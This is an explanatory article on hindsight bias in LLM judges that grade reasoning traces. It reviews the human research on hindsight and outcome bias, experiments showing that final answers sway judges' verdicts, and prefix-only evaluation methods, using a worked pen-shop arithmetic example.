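# Judging each reasoning step from its preceding context alone: hindsight bias in LLM judges

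## What is an LLM judge, and what does hindsight bias mean for one?

A large language model (LLM) usually works through a hard problem in writing before it answers. Developers often pass that working to a second model, called an LLM judge, which grades it step by step. If the judge reads the whole solution, the later steps and the answer may influence how it grades the early ones. This possible error is called hindsight bias, after the psychological term for people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. The proposed remedy is to show the judge only the question and the steps so far. The opposing view is that some steps make sense only in light of later ones, and that a judge that can't see those later steps will misgrade them.

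### Traces, steps and graders

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), divides a worked solution into the query (the question plus any supporting documents), the trace and the answer. A step is one unit of the trace that receives its own verdict, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Simple rules split the trace at sentence ends or blank lines, but models lay out their reasoning differently depending on their training data, so the same rule can produce coarse steps for one model and fine ones for another. Some researchers prompt a language model to split the trace instead.

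Final answers are much easier to grade than steps, but a solution can reach a right answer through a wrong step. A model may make two mistakes that cancel out, or it may guess the answer directly from the question and add invalid working, which Lee and Hockenmaier discuss as shortcut reasoning. This is common on hard problems. They cite figures from ProcessBench, a benchmark of errors in mathematical reasoning, which show that 51.8% of the solutions with a right answer on the olympiad-level problem set Omni-MATH had an invalid trace.

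*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluating the reasoning trace helps with debugging, since an accuracy score shows that a model failed on a problem but gives little help in finding where. Accuracy can also overstate a model's ability, because test questions sometimes end up in training data and a memorized answer gets the same mark as a reasoned one. The paper argues that evaluations should target both the trace's validity (whether the steps hold up) and its faithfulness (whether the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer). Hindsight bias affects judgments of validity, because the judge grades the steps as written, regardless of what happened inside the model.

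Developers also use step scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions, to steer a search through possible next steps, and to reward a model during training. A model trained this way can pick up any errors in the grading.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. Most often it is a general-purpose model with a grading instruction, and it gives its verdict in words, sometimes after reasoning first. A process reward model (PRM) is a narrower tool, typically a language model with a small extra output layer, trained on labelled steps to produce a number for each step. Some PRMs learn from people's verdicts on whether each step is right. Others learn from rollout labels. To label a step this way, a model continues from it many times, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This measures how promising the step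 is, so a step that contains a mistake can still get a high label.

An LLM judge's prompt determines how much of the trace it sees. Lee and Hockenmaier list three formats: judging the entire trace with a single verdict, finding the first wrong step given the entire trace, and judging one step given the query and the previous steps. Full-trace judging means grading steps with the whole trace in view. Prefix-only judging means grading a step from its prefix, which is the question and every step before it. The argument about hindsight bias implies that the same judge could reach different verdicts on the same step depending on which method is used, though the survey treats the choice as a matter of format.

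### Three ways for a step to fail

*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) grades reasoning steps on three properties. A step is correct if it is free of error, for instance in its arithmetic. It is relevant if it is grounded in the question and helps solve it. It is coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it. A step can fail on any one of these properties and still meet the other two.

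| What fails | Example step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | "Four pens at 3 dollars each cost 14 dollars." | The right calculation at the right moment, with the wrong result |
| Relevance | "Five pens would cost 15 dollars." | True, and it follows from the price, but Ana did not buy five |
| Coherence | "Taking the 12 dollars from 20 leaves 8," as the opening step | True and useful, but nothing before it has established the 12 |

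Do and colleagues offer some evidence that relevance and coherence provide information beyond whether each step is valid. When a solution to a grade-school problem contained at least one invalid step, it reached the right answer 52% of the time if all its steps were relevant and coherent, and 24% of the time otherwise. The comparison covers about 50 flawed solutions, so the gap is only suggestive.

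Papers use these terms differently. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step coherent if earlier steps supply what it presupposes. They distinguish this from validity because a reader may be able to deduce a step even when the trace has skipped its premise. Much other work treats coherence as part of validity, and Do and colleagues use "follows logically" to cover some of both. Coherence is also partly subjective. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the step "A part of something is present in that something", which one annotation project marked as necessary and another as unnecessary.

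A reasoning step can be logically correct even if it relies on a false fact. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) describes a trace that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is false, but the conclusion counts as logically correct because annotators judged each inference against the question and the preceding steps and took the stated facts for granted. Even with five annotators per item and several pilot rounds, agreement on the logical steps was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When a judge disagrees with a human label on a step, the label may therefore be unreliable.

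These definitions make it easier to justify hiding later steps when a judge rates coherence than when it rates relevance. Coherence is defined by how a step relates to what comes before it. Relevance depends on what a step contributes, which may become clear only later, and Jacovi and colleagues define it with respect to the final answer.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias in people

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the full account of the founding experiment on hindsight bias, from 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. A "Before" group was not told how the event ended. Four "After" groups read the same passage plus a sentence giving the ending, which was different for each group. For the war, the endings were a British victory, a Gurka victory,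 a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the passage.

In one run, the Before group, which was told no outcome, estimated the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while students who had read that the British won estimated it at 57.2%. False reports also raised estimates. The estimated probability of a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among those who believed it had happened. Over six runs with four different events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reports also changed how readers rated the importance of items in the passage on a seven-point scale. The remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 4.28 with no outcome given, 5.78 after a reported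 British victory and 4.11 after a reported Gurka victory.

Telling people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. In Fischhoff's second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and then answered as they thought they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than the Before group's.

Later research supports a modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a small overall correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found a mean effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between group averages in standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. Guilbault and colleagues also found that studies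 that tried to reduce the bias did not get smaller effects.

Direct replications of the 1975 work have been less successful. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists three attempts, two of which failed. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a mean d of 0.60. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 participants in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups, with a d of 0.12 when all comparisons were pooled. The bias in people is probably real, but it does not appear in every sample.

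Outcome bias is related to hindsight bias, but it changes how good a decision seems rather than how probable an ending seems, and it can occur even when the rater knows the probabilities exactly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students were told to rate the quality of the thinking behind the decision, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

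Participants rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap was 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

This experiment has replicated well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case in a preregistered study of 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, d was 0.77. The replication used a single scenario. Neither study included a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so neither can separate praise for good luck from blame for bad luck.

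### What carries over to a model

The term "hindsight bias" comes from Fischhoff, but the claim about LLM judges is closer in structure to the bypass case. This is because a judge rates how good a step was and rarely has to estimate how likely the ending was.

Baron and Hershey also give a test for when a shift of this sort is an error. If the physician knew something the raters didn't, a good outcome would be some evidence of a good decision, and raters could fairly use it. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving raters everything the physician knew. A judge grading a reasoning trace is in nearly the same position, because it can read the question and the earlier steps from which the model wrote each new one. But it can't see the model's internal computation. It may also be weaker than the model it grades, and may find a check in a later step that settles whether an earlier one was sound.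 Fischhoff similarly conceded that people can legitimately learn something about a war from how it ended.

An LLM judge shows hindsight bias when it is asked how good a step was given what preceded it, but the text after the step changes its verdict. If the judge is instead asked whether the step turned out to be true or useful, later text is ordinary evidence, and a verdict that changes because of it need not be biased.

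The mechanism behind hindsight bias in people does not apply to an LLM judge. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) traces the bias to people's failure to realise how much observing an event has changed their perception of the world. They misremember what they used to think, or cannot set aside what they now know. An LLM judge in a fresh session has no earlier opinion of the trace to misremember, and its verdict depends on its input, which includes the later steps. Do and colleagues also use the more literal term "information leakage" from future steps. For an LLM judge, "hindsight bias" describes a pattern in verdicts without implying anything about memory, and the size of the effect in people does not indicate its size in a model.

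The difference makes the model easier to study than a person. Fischhoff needed separate groups because people can't unlearn how a war ended. With a model, a researcher can judge the same step twice, once with the later steps included and once without, and compare the verdicts.

The human experiments don't settle whether any hindsight bias in an LLM judge would make it too lenient or too harsh. Fischhoff's readers found whatever ending they had been given more likely, whether or not it was true. A judge with the same habit would see early steps as leading naturally to wherever the trace went. Baron and Hershey's students rated decisions lower after a bad outcome, and a judge that behaved like them would be too harsh on sound early steps whenever it saw a wrong answer. Do and colleagues worry about leniency. They claim that judging the full trace inflates the perceived coherence of steps and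 hides early errors. Their method, Causal Stepwise Evaluation, is a form of prefix-only judging, which they say avoids this because the judge never receives the later steps or the answer.

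## How could seeing later steps distort the verdict on an earlier one?

A small arithmetic problem shows how reading ahead could change a verdict. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. Fifteen pens are broken, and the shop sells the rest at 2 dollars each. Asked how much the shop takes in, a model writes three steps:

1. 12 × 8 = 98.
2. Removing the 15 broken pens leaves 81.
3. 81 pens at 2 dollars each bring in 162 dollars.

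The answer is right, but step 1 is wrong, because 12 × 8 is 96, not 98. Step 2 also doesn't follow from step 1, because 98 − 15 is 83, not 81. The 81 is 96 − 15, but 96 appears nowhere in the trace.

A judge that sees only the question and step 1 can check only the multiplication. At step 2, it has to compare 81 with 98 − 15. A judge that reads the whole trace has an easier option, which is to solve the problem itself, get 162 and see that the answers match. The 98 then looks like a typo, since the rest of the trace follows from 96. Step 2 also looks fine because 81 is the right number of pens, so both steps pass.

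A careful judge would multiply 12 by 8 regardless of what came next, but later text may give a less careful judge several reasons to skip the calculation.

### Later steps that rely on a result, or repair it

An earlier number can look correct because later steps use it. Suppose the model had carried its mistake through, writing 98, then 83, then 166 dollars. Each step after the first would follow from the one before, so a judge that mainly checks whether the steps are consistent would find nothing wrong.

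Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, found signs that later steps can distort the verdict on earlier ones. They were auditing a metric that counts a right answer only if an LLM judge also approves the reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged them in controlled ways. One edit replaced only the final answer with a wrong number. Another put the same wrong number everywhere the right answer had appeared, so that the reasoning supported it. The second edit damages more of the reasoning, yet two of the three judges accepted it more often. Acceptance rose from 18% to 25% for DeepSeek V4-Flash and from 34% to 54% for Qwen3.6. It fell from 71% to 62% for the third judge, a much smaller model called R1-distill.

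A third edit changed one number in the middle of the solution and kept the right answer. The three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of these solutions, nearly the same as for the undamaged ones (93%, 98% and 90%). Later steps that use the original number may have made the changed one look harmless. But most of these solutions were thousands of words long, and a judge could have overlooked one altered number. Taşaltı and colleagues never hid the later steps, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

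Later steps can also expose a mistake. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) built test cases by replacing one middle step of a sound solution with a version that doesn't follow. They left every later step unchanged, so the later text still reads as if the original step were there. One judge might use that text to infer the original meaning and miss the error, while another might detect the error because the replaced step no longer fits.

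A later step may also provide something that an earlier one lacked. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, assembled 1,001 mathematics solutions with flawed reasoning and right answers. They shuffled the steps in about a quarter of them, so that a step could use a number that was only worked out later. The shuffled steps contain everything the answer needs, but they don't follow in the order given. Many of the nine models they tested struggled with this group, even though the grading instructions included a shuffled solution as an example of bad work. All nine did poorly on solutions with an essential step missing, and the 195 people who graded a sample of the easier problems were close to chance on these.

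Hiding later steps would prevent only some of this gap-filling, because a judge can also fill a gap from the question or from its own knowledge. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, describes a solution that derives a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it without needing later text to supply the rule. Likewise, in the pen problem, a judge that sees only the first two steps could work out from the question that 81 pens remain and pass step 2 for that reason.

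Some of these cases are also open to argument. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a collector has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution uses a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there are 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which the student never wrote. But the solution did include, in words, the fact that 20 and its double make 60. That confirms the answer without deriving it, and graders could reasonably differ on how much credit it deserves.

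The evidence on repaired mistakes is limited. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions and labelled the first false step in each. Twenty-four solutions reached the right answer despite a false step. In eight of these, the model had made the mistake while exploring an approach or had fixed it before the end. Judges caught 45% of those eight on average, compared with 62% of all flawed solutions. They did no better on mistakes in side remarks, which nothing later repaired, so the repair may not explain the lower rate.

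### What happens when only the answer changes

Seeing the final answer could affect the judge's verdict on every step. A correct answer gives the judge some reason to trust the steps that led to it, while a wrong answer gives it reason to look for a faulty step.

Yeadon and colleagues tested this by keeping the solution fixed and changing only the reference answer, which the judge's prompt described as known to be correct. Seven LLM judges had to say whether the solution contained an error and, if so, name the first wrong step.

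For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, the researchers told the judges that the wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the judges had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no reference answer. In 177 cases, a judge with no reference answer had identified the exact step containing the error. Judges given the false answer passed the solution in 98 of these cases (55%), compared with only 2 when given the true answer.

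The researchers then took 50 sound solutions and told the judges that a different, wrong answer was correct. Flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the judge blamed a step inside the reasoning rather than the conclusion, although the reasoning hadn't changed. LLM judges, much like Baron and Hershey's students, can therefore be too lenient or too harsh depending on whether the outcome looks good.

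More capable judges were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it had no reference answer, but 19% when the prompt endorsed the wrong answer.

The effect of giving judges the true reference answer also depended on whether the solution's final answer was correct. In a larger comparison with eight judges, it raised detection by 30 points on solutions with wrong final answers. On the 24 flawed solutions with correct final answers, detection changed by −8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3. Judges given the answer also flagged a step after the true first error in 35% of flawed solutions, up from 21% without it. This fits the claim that early errors get missed, but the judges also named the exact step more often, 38% of the time rather than 26%, because they missed fewer flawed solutions altogether.

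This is a stronger signal than most full-trace judges get. An ordinary judge sees the trace's own answer and has to decide whether to believe it. To test something closer to that situation, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a judge had passed, added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. Across four open-weight models, between 50% and 87% of the verdicts flipped to invalid. Taşaltı and colleagues likewise found that changing only the last number cut acceptance from 93% to 18% for V4-Flash and from 98% to 34% for Qwen3.6. For R1-distill, acceptance fell only from 90% to 71%.

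Judges should reject a solution with a wrong answer, so those drops are not mistakes in themselves. What Sun and colleagues' judges wrote about the reasoning is more telling. In a further test, the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal representation of the right answer with that of the wrong one. The verdicts flipped at similar rates, and the judges became much more likely to point out the flaw in the reasoning, which they had previously missed or explained away.

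Earlier reasoning can also distort the verdict on what follows it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that fluent reasoning makes weaker judges more likely to accept a wrong answer.

A direct test of hindsight bias would change only the final answer in a trace and collect a separate rating for each earlier step. No published study appears to have done this. Yeadon and colleagues come closest, but their judges named only one step per solution, and the study varied the reference answer rather than the trace's own answer. Sun and colleagues and Taşaltı and colleagues collected verdicts on whole solutions. None of the three studies measured how the answer changes ratings of coherence or relevance. A visible answer clearly affects how judges assess reasoning, but the size of its effect on individual step ratings is unknown.

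### When the answer is fair evidence

Some of this influence is rational. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of steps are sound, that a right answer follows a sound step 90% of the time, and that it follows a flawed step 40% of the time. Out of 100 steps, 63 are sound and lead to a right answer, and 12 are flawed and lead to one anyway. The probability that a step is flawed, given a right answer, is then

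P(flawed | right) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16.

The probability that a step is flawed falls from 30% to 16% if the answer is right and rises to 72% if it is wrong, since 18 of the 25 steps that lead to a wrong answer are flawed. A judge that ignored the answer would therefore lose evidence about the step.

Real solutions can show a similar pattern. In Yeadon and colleagues' data, 107 of the 237 solutions (45%) contained a false step, but only 24 of the 154 with a right answer did (16%). Yeadon and colleagues accept that relying on a trustworthy reference answer is "not necessarily irrational". But a right answer is much weaker evidence that the steps are correct on problems as hard as ProcessBench's olympiad set, where flawed solutions often reach the right answer.

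The calculation starts only from how often steps are flawed, but a real judge can also read the step. If it does the multiplication and puts the probability that "12 × 8 = 98" is wrong at 99%, then by the same numbers a right final answer should lower that only to about 98%. The odds of a flaw fall from 99 to 1 to 44 to 1, so the judge should still reject the step. If it passes the step because the final answer is right, it gives that weak evidence more weight than its own check of the multiplication.

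Even a perfectly calibrated update can produce a bad grade. A judge that has only the 16% figure and must choose pass or fail will pass every step that led to a right answer, including the 12 flawed ones. Developers use step-by-step grading largely to find bad reasoning behind right answers, since checking the answer would catch most other failures. A judge that relies on the answer will miss that reasoning. If the developer then adds the step grades to a separate score for the answer, the answer counts twice.

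### Justified, true or useful?

Whether the influence of later text is a mistake also depends on what the judge is asked: whether a step was justified by what preceded it, whether it is true, or whether it helped solve the problem. The answers differ for the pen trace.

| Step | Justified by what preceded it? | True? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 98 | No | No | No, since nothing later uses 98 |
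| Removing 15 leaves 81 | No, since 98 − 15 is 83 | Yes | Yes, it gives the number to sell |
| 81 pens bring in 162 dollars | Yes | Yes | Yes, it gives the answer |

Step 2 is true and useful, and a judge would be right to pass it on those grounds. But the judge would be wrong to call it coherent, because the step contradicts the line above.

Once the model has written a step, later text can't change whether that step is justified, so nothing later in the trace can make 81 follow from 98. Later text can affect only the judge's verdict. If the trace went on to say "check: 12 × 8 is 96", a judge that had missed the error might now see it. When later text changes a verdict, the judge has either corrected its own mistake or made a new one. Causal inference has a related rule against adjusting for events that come after the cause under study.

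The hindsight argument is strongest here. Hiding later steps removes a source of distortion without removing anything needed to answer the question. It doesn't guarantee better grades, because a weak judge also loses hints that would have helped it, and which effect is larger has to be measured.

Truth is different because later text can be direct evidence for it. A trace might guess that *x* = 3 and then substitute 3 back into the equation to confirm it. A judge asked whether the guess was true should use that check. The case for hiding later text from a judge therefore needs evidence that judges give it more weight than it deserves. Yeadon and colleagues provide some. Their labels mark the first false statement and don't penalise a plausible claim for lacking a justification, so their experiment is mainly about truth. Their judges dropped many correct diagnoses after a false assurance about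 the answer. But the judges had been told to trust that assurance, so it is hard to say how much of the change was unreasonable.

A step's usefulness depends on the steps that follow it. A definition may look pointless until a later step needs it, and a judge that can't see that later step can only predict whether the definition will help. Developers need this kind of prediction while a model is still writing, because no later steps exist yet. To justify hiding the later steps of a finished trace, we would need evidence that the judge's predictions are more accurate than the ratings it gives after reading the whole trace.

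*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that LLM judges passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required calculation. In the prompt, the researchers asked whether the answer followed, and a reader who can infer the missing calculation may fairly say yes. The paper therefore treats the figures as a measure of how little judges react to missing steps, not as proof that they accept invalid reasoning.

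Do and colleagues use "coherence" to mean whether a step is justified, but they also hide later steps when grading relevance and correctness. For those two properties, the argument about hindsight does not justify hiding later steps without evidence that doing so makes the judge's grades more accurate.

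## How does prefix-only judging work, step by step?

Do and colleagues built Causal Stepwise Evaluation around a single request, which they repeat for every step of a finished trace:

Eval_aspect(Step_k | Q, C_<k), where C_<k = {Step_1, ..., Step_k−1}

Q is the question, k is the step number, and the aspect is relevance or coherence. The vertical bar means "given", so the judge grades step k using only the question and the steps before it. Correctness is tested in the same way. A solution passes on an aspect only if every step passes.

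"Causal" refers to the order of the text. A language model writes each step from what it has already written, and the judge reads in the same order. The method doesn't measure what a step caused. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define that separately, for models that work on software through a series of actions. The effect of replacing action a with action a′ is

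E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | everything before the action],

where Y is 1 if the task ends in success and 0 if it fails. To estimate it, they rerun the model many times from the same point. Both definitions rely on the prefix alone, and He and colleagues argue that a judge who also sees later actions or the outcome is measuring something else. But the two can disagree about a step. An incoherent step may do no damage, and a coherent one may lead nowhere.

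### Splitting the trace

Where steps are divided matters more when the judge can't read ahead. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which software splits a solution at blank lines, so the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" become one step and the equation they introduce becomes the next. A prefix-only judge has to grade this half-sentence without the equation, which counts as later text, whereas a full-trace judge can read the two together.

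Xiong and colleagues trained the solving model to divide its reasoning into steps as it writes. Each step should serve one purpose and follow an unbroken line of reasoning. A new step should begin when the model moves to a new phase, such as from solving for a variable to checking the answer. This also produces fewer steps, so fewer calls to the judge are needed.

### The pen trace, call by call

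In the pen problem, a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, 15 pens are broken, and the rest sell at 2 dollars each. The judge should give these verdicts on the three steps:

| Call | What the judge sees | Correct? | Coherent? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and "12 × 8 = 98" | No, the product is 96 | Yes, the question supplies both numbers | Yes, the total is needed |
| 2 | The same, plus "Removing the 15 broken pens leaves 81" | Yes, 81 pens do remain | No, 98 − 15 is 83 | Yes |
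| 3 | The same, plus "81 pens at 2 dollars each bring in 162 dollars" | Yes | Yes, it follows from step 2 | Yes |

The solution passes on relevance and fails on correctness and coherence, although its answer is right.

In the first call, the judge's input leaves out the later steps, where the model uses 81 and arrives at 162 dollars. The judge therefore passes step 1 on relevance, even though no later step uses the 98. The input to the third call includes 162, because that number is part of the step being judged, but it doesn't indicate whether 162 is right. Do and colleagues also give the judge no reference solution to compare with. A careless prompt could still leak information, for example through a heading such as "step 3 of 3", which would show that the trace is about to end.

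In the second call, the judge can still work out the 81 from the question instead of comparing it with step 1. That would test the step's correctness rather than its coherence with step 1, so the prompt has to specify which one to judge.

The rule that every step must pass is strict on long solutions. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another. A sound solution with 13 steps would then pass only about 51% of the time (0.95¹³). Jacovi and colleagues also require every step to be correct, but they don't fail a solution for containing an irrelevant step.

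A judge that gives each step a score between 0 and 1 needs another way to combine the scores. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the lowest score, and *VisualPRM* (2025), a reward model for problems that include images, uses the average. If twelve steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.2, the product is 0.11, the minimum is 0.2 and the average is 0.89, so averaging nearly hides the bad step.

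### What to do after the first error

If the model had carried its mistake through to 83 and then 166 dollars, the later steps would follow from a wrong number. A judge can stop at the step with the 98 or grade the remaining steps too.

Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of mathematics solutions and trained their reward model only on labels up to the first wrong step. This reduced the labelling work. It also simplified the comparison with training on final answers, because the step labels on a flawed solution added only the location of its first mistake.

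*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives a more principled reason to stop at the first error. Later steps inherit that error, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct by itself. The paper labels prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is flawed if it contains an error, which makes every longer prefix flawed too, so the task becomes locating the first error. Jacovi and colleagues likewise leave the correctness of a logical step undefined if the step follows an incorrect one.

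Do and colleagues' formula assigns a verdict to every step, including those after an error. Under that definition, 83 and 166 are both coherent. The judge has to accept the 98 as given to reach this verdict, because if it recalculates from the question, it will reject a step that follows from the preceding ones. The coherence scores alone therefore don't show that the last two numbers are wrong.

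Other rules for grading the later steps do record when a step depends on an earlier mistake. The prompt in *PRISM* (2026) tells the judge to mark such a step wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) does the same but allows for models that correct themselves, so a step that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach is marked right. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses a third label, "accumulation error", for a step that is valid in itself but rests on a wrong premise. Both 83 and 166 would get this label. The third label preserves the most information because it separates new mistakes from inherited ones.

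The original pen trace is harder to classify. Its second step uses the right number, 81, without saying that 98 was wrong. Judged against its prefix, that step is a second error, although one could call it a silent correction.

### What the extra readings cost

In prefix-only judging, the judge reads the early steps many times. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 450 sound mathematics solutions in Mittal and Arike's tests have a median of 13 steps, so this example has 13 steps of 60 tokens each, after a question of 100 tokens.

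A full-trace judge reads 100 + 13 × 60 = 880 tokens. A prefix-only judge reads 100 + 60k tokens to grade step k, which over 13 calls comes to

13 × 100 + 60 × (1 + 2 + ... + 13) = 1,300 + 5,460 = 6,760 tokens.

Prefix-only judging therefore uses 7.7 times as many tokens. The ratio grows with trace length because each step reappears in every later call. With 100 steps of the same size, prefix-only judging uses 313,000 tokens instead of 6,100, a ratio of 51. Separate calls for relevance, coherence and correctness would triple the prefix-only figure. These totals exclude the grading instructions and the judge's output.

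Caching removes most of the repetition. A typical language model's computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a step at the end leaves all the earlier results unchanged, and a server can store them for the next call. In the best case, the 13 calls process only 880 new tokens and take the other 5,880 from the cache. The cached tokens still require some computation, because the model uses their stored results when processing new tokens, but far less than processing them again would.

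To get this saving, each call must begin with exactly the same text as the one before. Some prompts don't, such as the one in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, which has one field for the previous steps and another for the current step. Step 1 is the current step in the first call and moves to the other field in the second, so the model has to process it again. With this layout, the 13 calls process about 1,600 new tokens. The calls for coherence also can't reuse anything from the calls for relevance if the grading instruction for each aspect comes first, but they can share the question and the steps if it comes last.

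A judge that stops at the first error also saves money. If the fourth step is wrong, the judge reads 1,000 tokens in total over four calls, even without a cache, which is not much more than one full reading.

### Showing the judge only the premises

Even with the later steps hidden, much of what the judge reads may be irrelevant to the step it is grading. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed showing the judge only the statements that the step relies on. Their aim was to reduce distraction, not hindsight bias. When they asked ChatGPT to check whole solutions, it approved nearly all of them, sound or not, and they suspected that irrelevant statements were distracting it.

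In their format, called Natural Program, the solving model first numbers the facts in the question. It then cites the numbers that each step uses. The pen trace would look like this:

- #1 The shop has 12 boxes.
- #2 Each box holds 8 pens.
- #3 Fifteen pens are broken.
- #4 The remaining pens sell at 2 dollars each.
- #5 How much does the shop take in?
- #6 (by #1 #2) 12 × 8 = 98.
- #7 (by #3 #6) Removing the 15 broken pens leaves 81.
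- #8 (by #4 #5 #7) 81 pens at 2 dollars each bring in 162 dollars.

To check #7, the judge sees #3, #6 and #7. Hiding the question makes it harder for the judge to solve the problem itself and excuse the step because 81 is the right number. It could still do so by redoing the multiplication, since #6 shows 12 × 8. The judge may also use common knowledge that the list leaves out, such as the number of days in November.

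Ling and colleagues' method depends on complete citations, because a sound step will look unsupported if the model omits a premise it used. The method also requires the solving model to write in a specific format, which most models don't do unless prompted.

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by finding the premises afterwards. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, and ask a model to pick these out from the prefix. Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of the premises in each of four sets of mathematics problems. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and the researchers disagreed with 4 of the 71 they checked by hand. They also tried asking about each pair of steps separately, which takes 78 questions for a 13-step trace, but the model then marked too many steps as premises.

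Once it has a step's premises, the judge checks the arithmetic by reading the step alone and the logic by reading the step with its premises. A program then follows the links between steps to find accumulation errors.

The comparison judge, called "Full Context", saw only the question and the steps so far, so it was a prefix-only judge despite its name. Restricting its input further to the premises raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on grade-school problems from 69% to 80%. Hindsight bias can't explain this gain, because neither judge saw any later steps. A shorter input can help for other reasons, which complicates any comparison between prefix-only and full-trace judges. On the harder MATH problems, however, the same restriction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the steps of correct solutions from 99% to 92%.

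Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, find premises the same way but use other software for part of the checking. They split the trace into sentences and set aside those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". A search tool looks for evidence on factual claims. For logical claims, a language model translates the premises and the conclusion into formulas, and a solver called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. Fluent writing can't affect the solver's test, although the translation may still go wrong.

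These checkers mostly treat a premise as either usable or not. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) instead scores each claim from 0 to 1 on how reliably it follows from the claims before it, and allows for uncertain premises.

### Judges that see their own earlier verdicts

Do and colleagues' formula includes the earlier steps but not the judge's verdicts on them, so in the second call on the pen trace, the judge isn't told that step 1 has already failed. *StepWiser* works the same way. Its judge gets the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, and writes out its reasoning before it decides.

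*VisualPRM* turns the task into a conversation. The first message contains the problem and the first step, and each later message adds the next step. At each point, the judge can see its previous verdicts but not the later steps. In *GenPRM* (2025), the judge also sees its written reasons for earlier verdicts and the results of any code it ran to check them.

Judging every step in one conversation saves the judge from redoing its work. If it has already noted that 12 × 8 is 96, it can use that at step 2. But it may also repeat its mistakes. A judge that passed step 1 sees that approval when it reads step 2, and may be less likely to question the 98. Separate calls avoid this because the judge doesn't see its earlier verdicts. They can also run at the same time, whereas a conversation has to proceed in order.

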